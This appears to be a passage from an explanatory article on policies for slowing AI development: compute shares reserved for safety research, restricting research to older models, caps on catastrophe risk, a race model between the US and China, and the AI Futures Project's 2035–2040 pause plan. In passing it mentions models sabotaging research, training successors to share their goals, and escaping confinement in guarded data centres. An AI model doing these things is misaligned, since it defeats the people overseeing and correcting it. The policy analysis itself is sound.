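Another option is to require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses, for example 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to safety research. Since regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share. If a company used this share to improve its models, its competitors would get the benefits without using their own computing power. However, companies might keep their best code out of these experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share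 of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

In Gan's scenario, leaving 5 percent of computing power for capability research would lengthen the takeoff period to about 33 months. The share of computing power given to safety research matters at least as much as the delay. If the company in the steady slowdown raised that share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 47 to about 16 percent, with no change in the pace of development.

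The government could instead restrict which models companies use for their own AI research. In the group's example, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule slows development most when each new model would greatly speed up research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to change little. The rule also delays the point when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

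The most ambitious option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. The AI Futures Project admits that 1 percent a month is enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

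The group prefers the cap in principle because it wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff period. Going too quickly is more dangerous then, and each month would achieve more because more capable AI systems could help with alignment and government. A fixed share of computing power instead gives most of the extra time early, as the table shows. A cap also rewards precautions other than slowing down, such as withdrawing a misbehaving model. Gan's limit of 0.049 a month is close to this cap for three companies combined, but in his version the company responds only by slowing down and doing more safety research. His result is therefore a warning about using a cap only to control speed, not an estimate of what a well-run cap would achieve.

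A cap would be hard to run well. Assessors would have to quantify the risk of something that has never happened, while companies pressed them for lower estimates. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a rule that gives every company the same computing shares. And because the cap covers near-term danger, it may not encourage research whose benefits would come only years later.

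The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. But it accepts that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that an agency with the power to compel audits may require a new law. Until then, companies could agree to audits voluntarily, but they could withdraw.

Another objection is that capabilities can build up out of public view. Customers find faults that developers miss, and a pause on new models interrupts this feedback. If researchers keep improving their methods during the pause, the first large model after it could combine a year of changes that nobody outside the laboratory has used. The nine-month rule would help because a company could sell a new model immediately but would have to wait before using it for research. The public would then gain experience with each model before the company used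 it to build the next.

### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

A government that slows its own companies would like to promise its citizens that the danger each month will stay below some level, and that the slowdown won't let a rival take the lead. Gan asks when it can keep both promises. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which the government doesn't know when it writes its rules.

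In his scenario, the danger limit is the same 0.049 a month as before. The deadline requires AI to reach every level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so the takeoff period can last at most 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Safety knowledge S therefore has to reach at least

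ln(2.82 / 0.049) ≈ 4.05,

which means halving the danger almost six times.

If the company used all its computing power for safety research, S would grow by about 0.236 a month, so it would need at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30. But if safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take at least 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 17.2/30, or about 57 percent, of the assumed productivity. The real minimum is higher, because this calculation leaves no computing power for developing the models.

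A government that cannot rule out lower productivity has to choose between guaranteeing the danger limit and guaranteeing the finish date. If it insists on the danger limit, the delay grows. At half the assumed productivity, the company in Gan's simulation falls 25 months behind its full-speed schedule, and at a quarter, 52 months. If the government fixes shares of computing power instead, development finishes on a known date, but the danger may be higher than expected.

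A limit on monthly danger also gives only a weak guarantee about the whole transition. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's limit for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. A government could limit cumulative hazard instead, though it would face the same deadline.

### Learning first, then repeating the original pace

Gan also describes a policy that would let a company keep both promises, which he calls "learn, then replay". The company first uses all its computing power for safety research for 12 months. It then develops its models at the pace it would have followed without the delay, reaching each capability level exactly a year late.

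The policy relies on the same growth in computing power that causes a compute overhang. After the year's wait, the company needs only one eighth of its computing power to match its original pace, so it can use the other seven eighths for safety research, instead of faster development, while the models improve.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan has neither found a policy that keeps both nor shown that none exists. At the productivity the scenario assumes, the probability of catastrophe is about 2 percent under the policy and 75 percent at full speed. If productivity is only 69 percent of that, the probability under the policy rises to 8 percent.

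The result depends on using the spare chips for safety research in the second phase too. If safety research returned to its usual 5 percent of computing power after the first year, it would have to be 8 percent more productive than the scenario assumes for both promises to hold.

The loss falls on customers, who receive nothing from the company until the takeoff period ends at month 30. They lose all of the first two years' services but only 13 percent of the total value over five years, because most of that value comes later, when the models are better and chips are more plentiful.

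A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for its chips, let alone double their number every six months. Gan assumes that computing power grows regardless of what the company does. In practice, the policy would probably need government money or very patient investors.

A less severe version may be more realistic. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the company can keep both promises by learning for 7.5 months. It then gives 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose about half the value of their services in the first two years, but only 4.1 percent over five years. The probability of catastrophe is again about 8 percent. This version leaves no room for error, because the danger reaches the limit just as the takeoff period ends.

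Both versions also work only if early safety research keeps protecting people from later models. If half the knowledge from that research goes out of date during the takeoff period, even the more severe version works only if safety research is more productive than the scenario assumes. OpenAI had difficulty carrying safety over from Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra, which is a reason to take this problem seriously.

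### How much time do rivals allow?

Amodei hopes that slowing capability gains would give safety researchers an extra year or two. In Gan's scenario, a two-year pause at the start, followed by the original pace, would reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 18 percent, compared with 40 percent for a one-year pause. Whether anyone could take that much time depends on competing companies and countries.

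Gan models three companies that compete for a commercial prize. Each gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but, when choosing its speed, counts only a third of the danger that speed adds. A racing company therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard. If the companies decided together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. They would use 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research instead of 50 percent, and the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent.

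Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would use half their computing power for capability research, which means the model does not independently predict a race. But it does explain why one company's restraint achieves less than a rule for all of them, because when one company slows down, its competitors slow down by less.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability. If American companies stopped, it thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods. The first of Amodei's extra years might therefore pass before China caught up, but the second would probably require China's cooperation.

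Gan shows why catching up can take longer than the original lead. In his model, copying from the leader closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but less as the gap narrows. As a result, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a rival that has stopped.

He also tests what happens when the leading country slows down while the other continues at full speed. The result depends on whether the first country to finish the takeoff period can protect everyone from the other's AI. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the world.

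| Policy in the leading country | If the first to finish ends the danger | If both countries must finish safely |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety research | 41% | 86% |
| Limit on monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |
| Older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The limit on monthly hazard and the restriction to older models lower the risk from the leading country's own AI, but they raise the global risk in the first column. Both make the leader wait at high levels of capability, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems. The AI Futures Project's preference for late delay is therefore harder to defend if a rival is racing. In the second column, no policy by one country helps much, because the other country has to go through its own dangerous transition.

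Slowing down could sometimes preserve a lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, and if China steals a model soon after it is built, the United States gains little from having built it quickly. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing development while urgently improving security could leave the United States further ahead when AI becomes superhuman.

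An agreement could make a longer delay possible. In Gan's model, a two-year pause by both countries reduces the global risk from 80 to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both must finish safely, the risk with the pause is still 79 percent.

Such an agreement becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate, because each side has less time to respond to a secret advance. In Gan's example, the burden of the necessary monitoring exceeds the benefit of cooperation after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts about 25 months.

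Agreements between equals are more fragile. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and made all its progress through its own research, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The agreement would then never start at the monitoring cost in Gan's example, but it could start if monitoring cost half as much.

### A pause from 2035 to 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence by a decade. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the delay. The two governments reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance under joint limits, and pause development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Development resumes in 2040.

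The plan therefore combines several forms of delay. Until 2035, both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. During the pause, they use very large numbers of expert-level AI systems to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains that these systems would work in guarded data centres they could not escape. Their safety would depend mainly on this confinement, because nobody could yet be sure they had the right goals.

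This is a late pause, and Gan's scenario is generally an argument against late pauses. Plan A is meant to change the conditions that make them dangerous. Confinement should lower the state hazard of keeping powerful models, and the AI systems should make safety research much more productive. If either fails, five years is a long time to be exposed to the danger from AI at that level.

Plan A also tries to prevent either country from advancing in secret. The two countries would track the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both could inspect. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. These measures partly answer Gan's concern about long agreements, because in his example the country that cheats can use its ordinary research programme. They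 help less if a government openly abandons the agreement and takes control of the chips on its territory. The AI Futures Project compares such stockpiles to "dry tinder" and proposes a deterrent it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to wait much longer. Arms agreements often collapse. Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted about two years. Better chips and methods would also make dangerous AI cheaper to build, until inspectors could no longer find every computer capable of training it. A longer delay also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have helped prevent.

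Some critics think Plan A does too little to slow research. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argues that someone may discover a much more efficient way to train AI, which would make limits on large data centres useless. He would restrict the sharing of research, whereas Plan A would make it public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replies that restricting it would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter points out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out.

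Other readers would limit the supply of chips instead of building more data centres. One of them thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if methods kept improving. Limiting supply would also leave fewer chips for a sudden race if the agreement failed. Some want a delay of more than 25 years and hope to use the time to make people more intelligent. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would become more intelligent soon enough, and fears that some of those who did might build superintelligence even faster.

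Astral Codex Ten also expects objections from people who favour faster technological progress, such as the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen. It replies that AI at the level of top experts could bring extraordinary growth and a cure for cancer by 2035 without superintelligence. If that is right, pausing at this level would give up much less than stopping at today's level. But the argument depends on people being able to use millions of these systems safely, which is one of the things the pause is supposed to make possible.

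The plan also needs political support that does not yet exist. One reader in the EA Forum's thread on *AI 2040* doubts that such an unusual scenario will persuade policymakers. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Plan A would allow the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but that Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, does not expect people to solve it in time.
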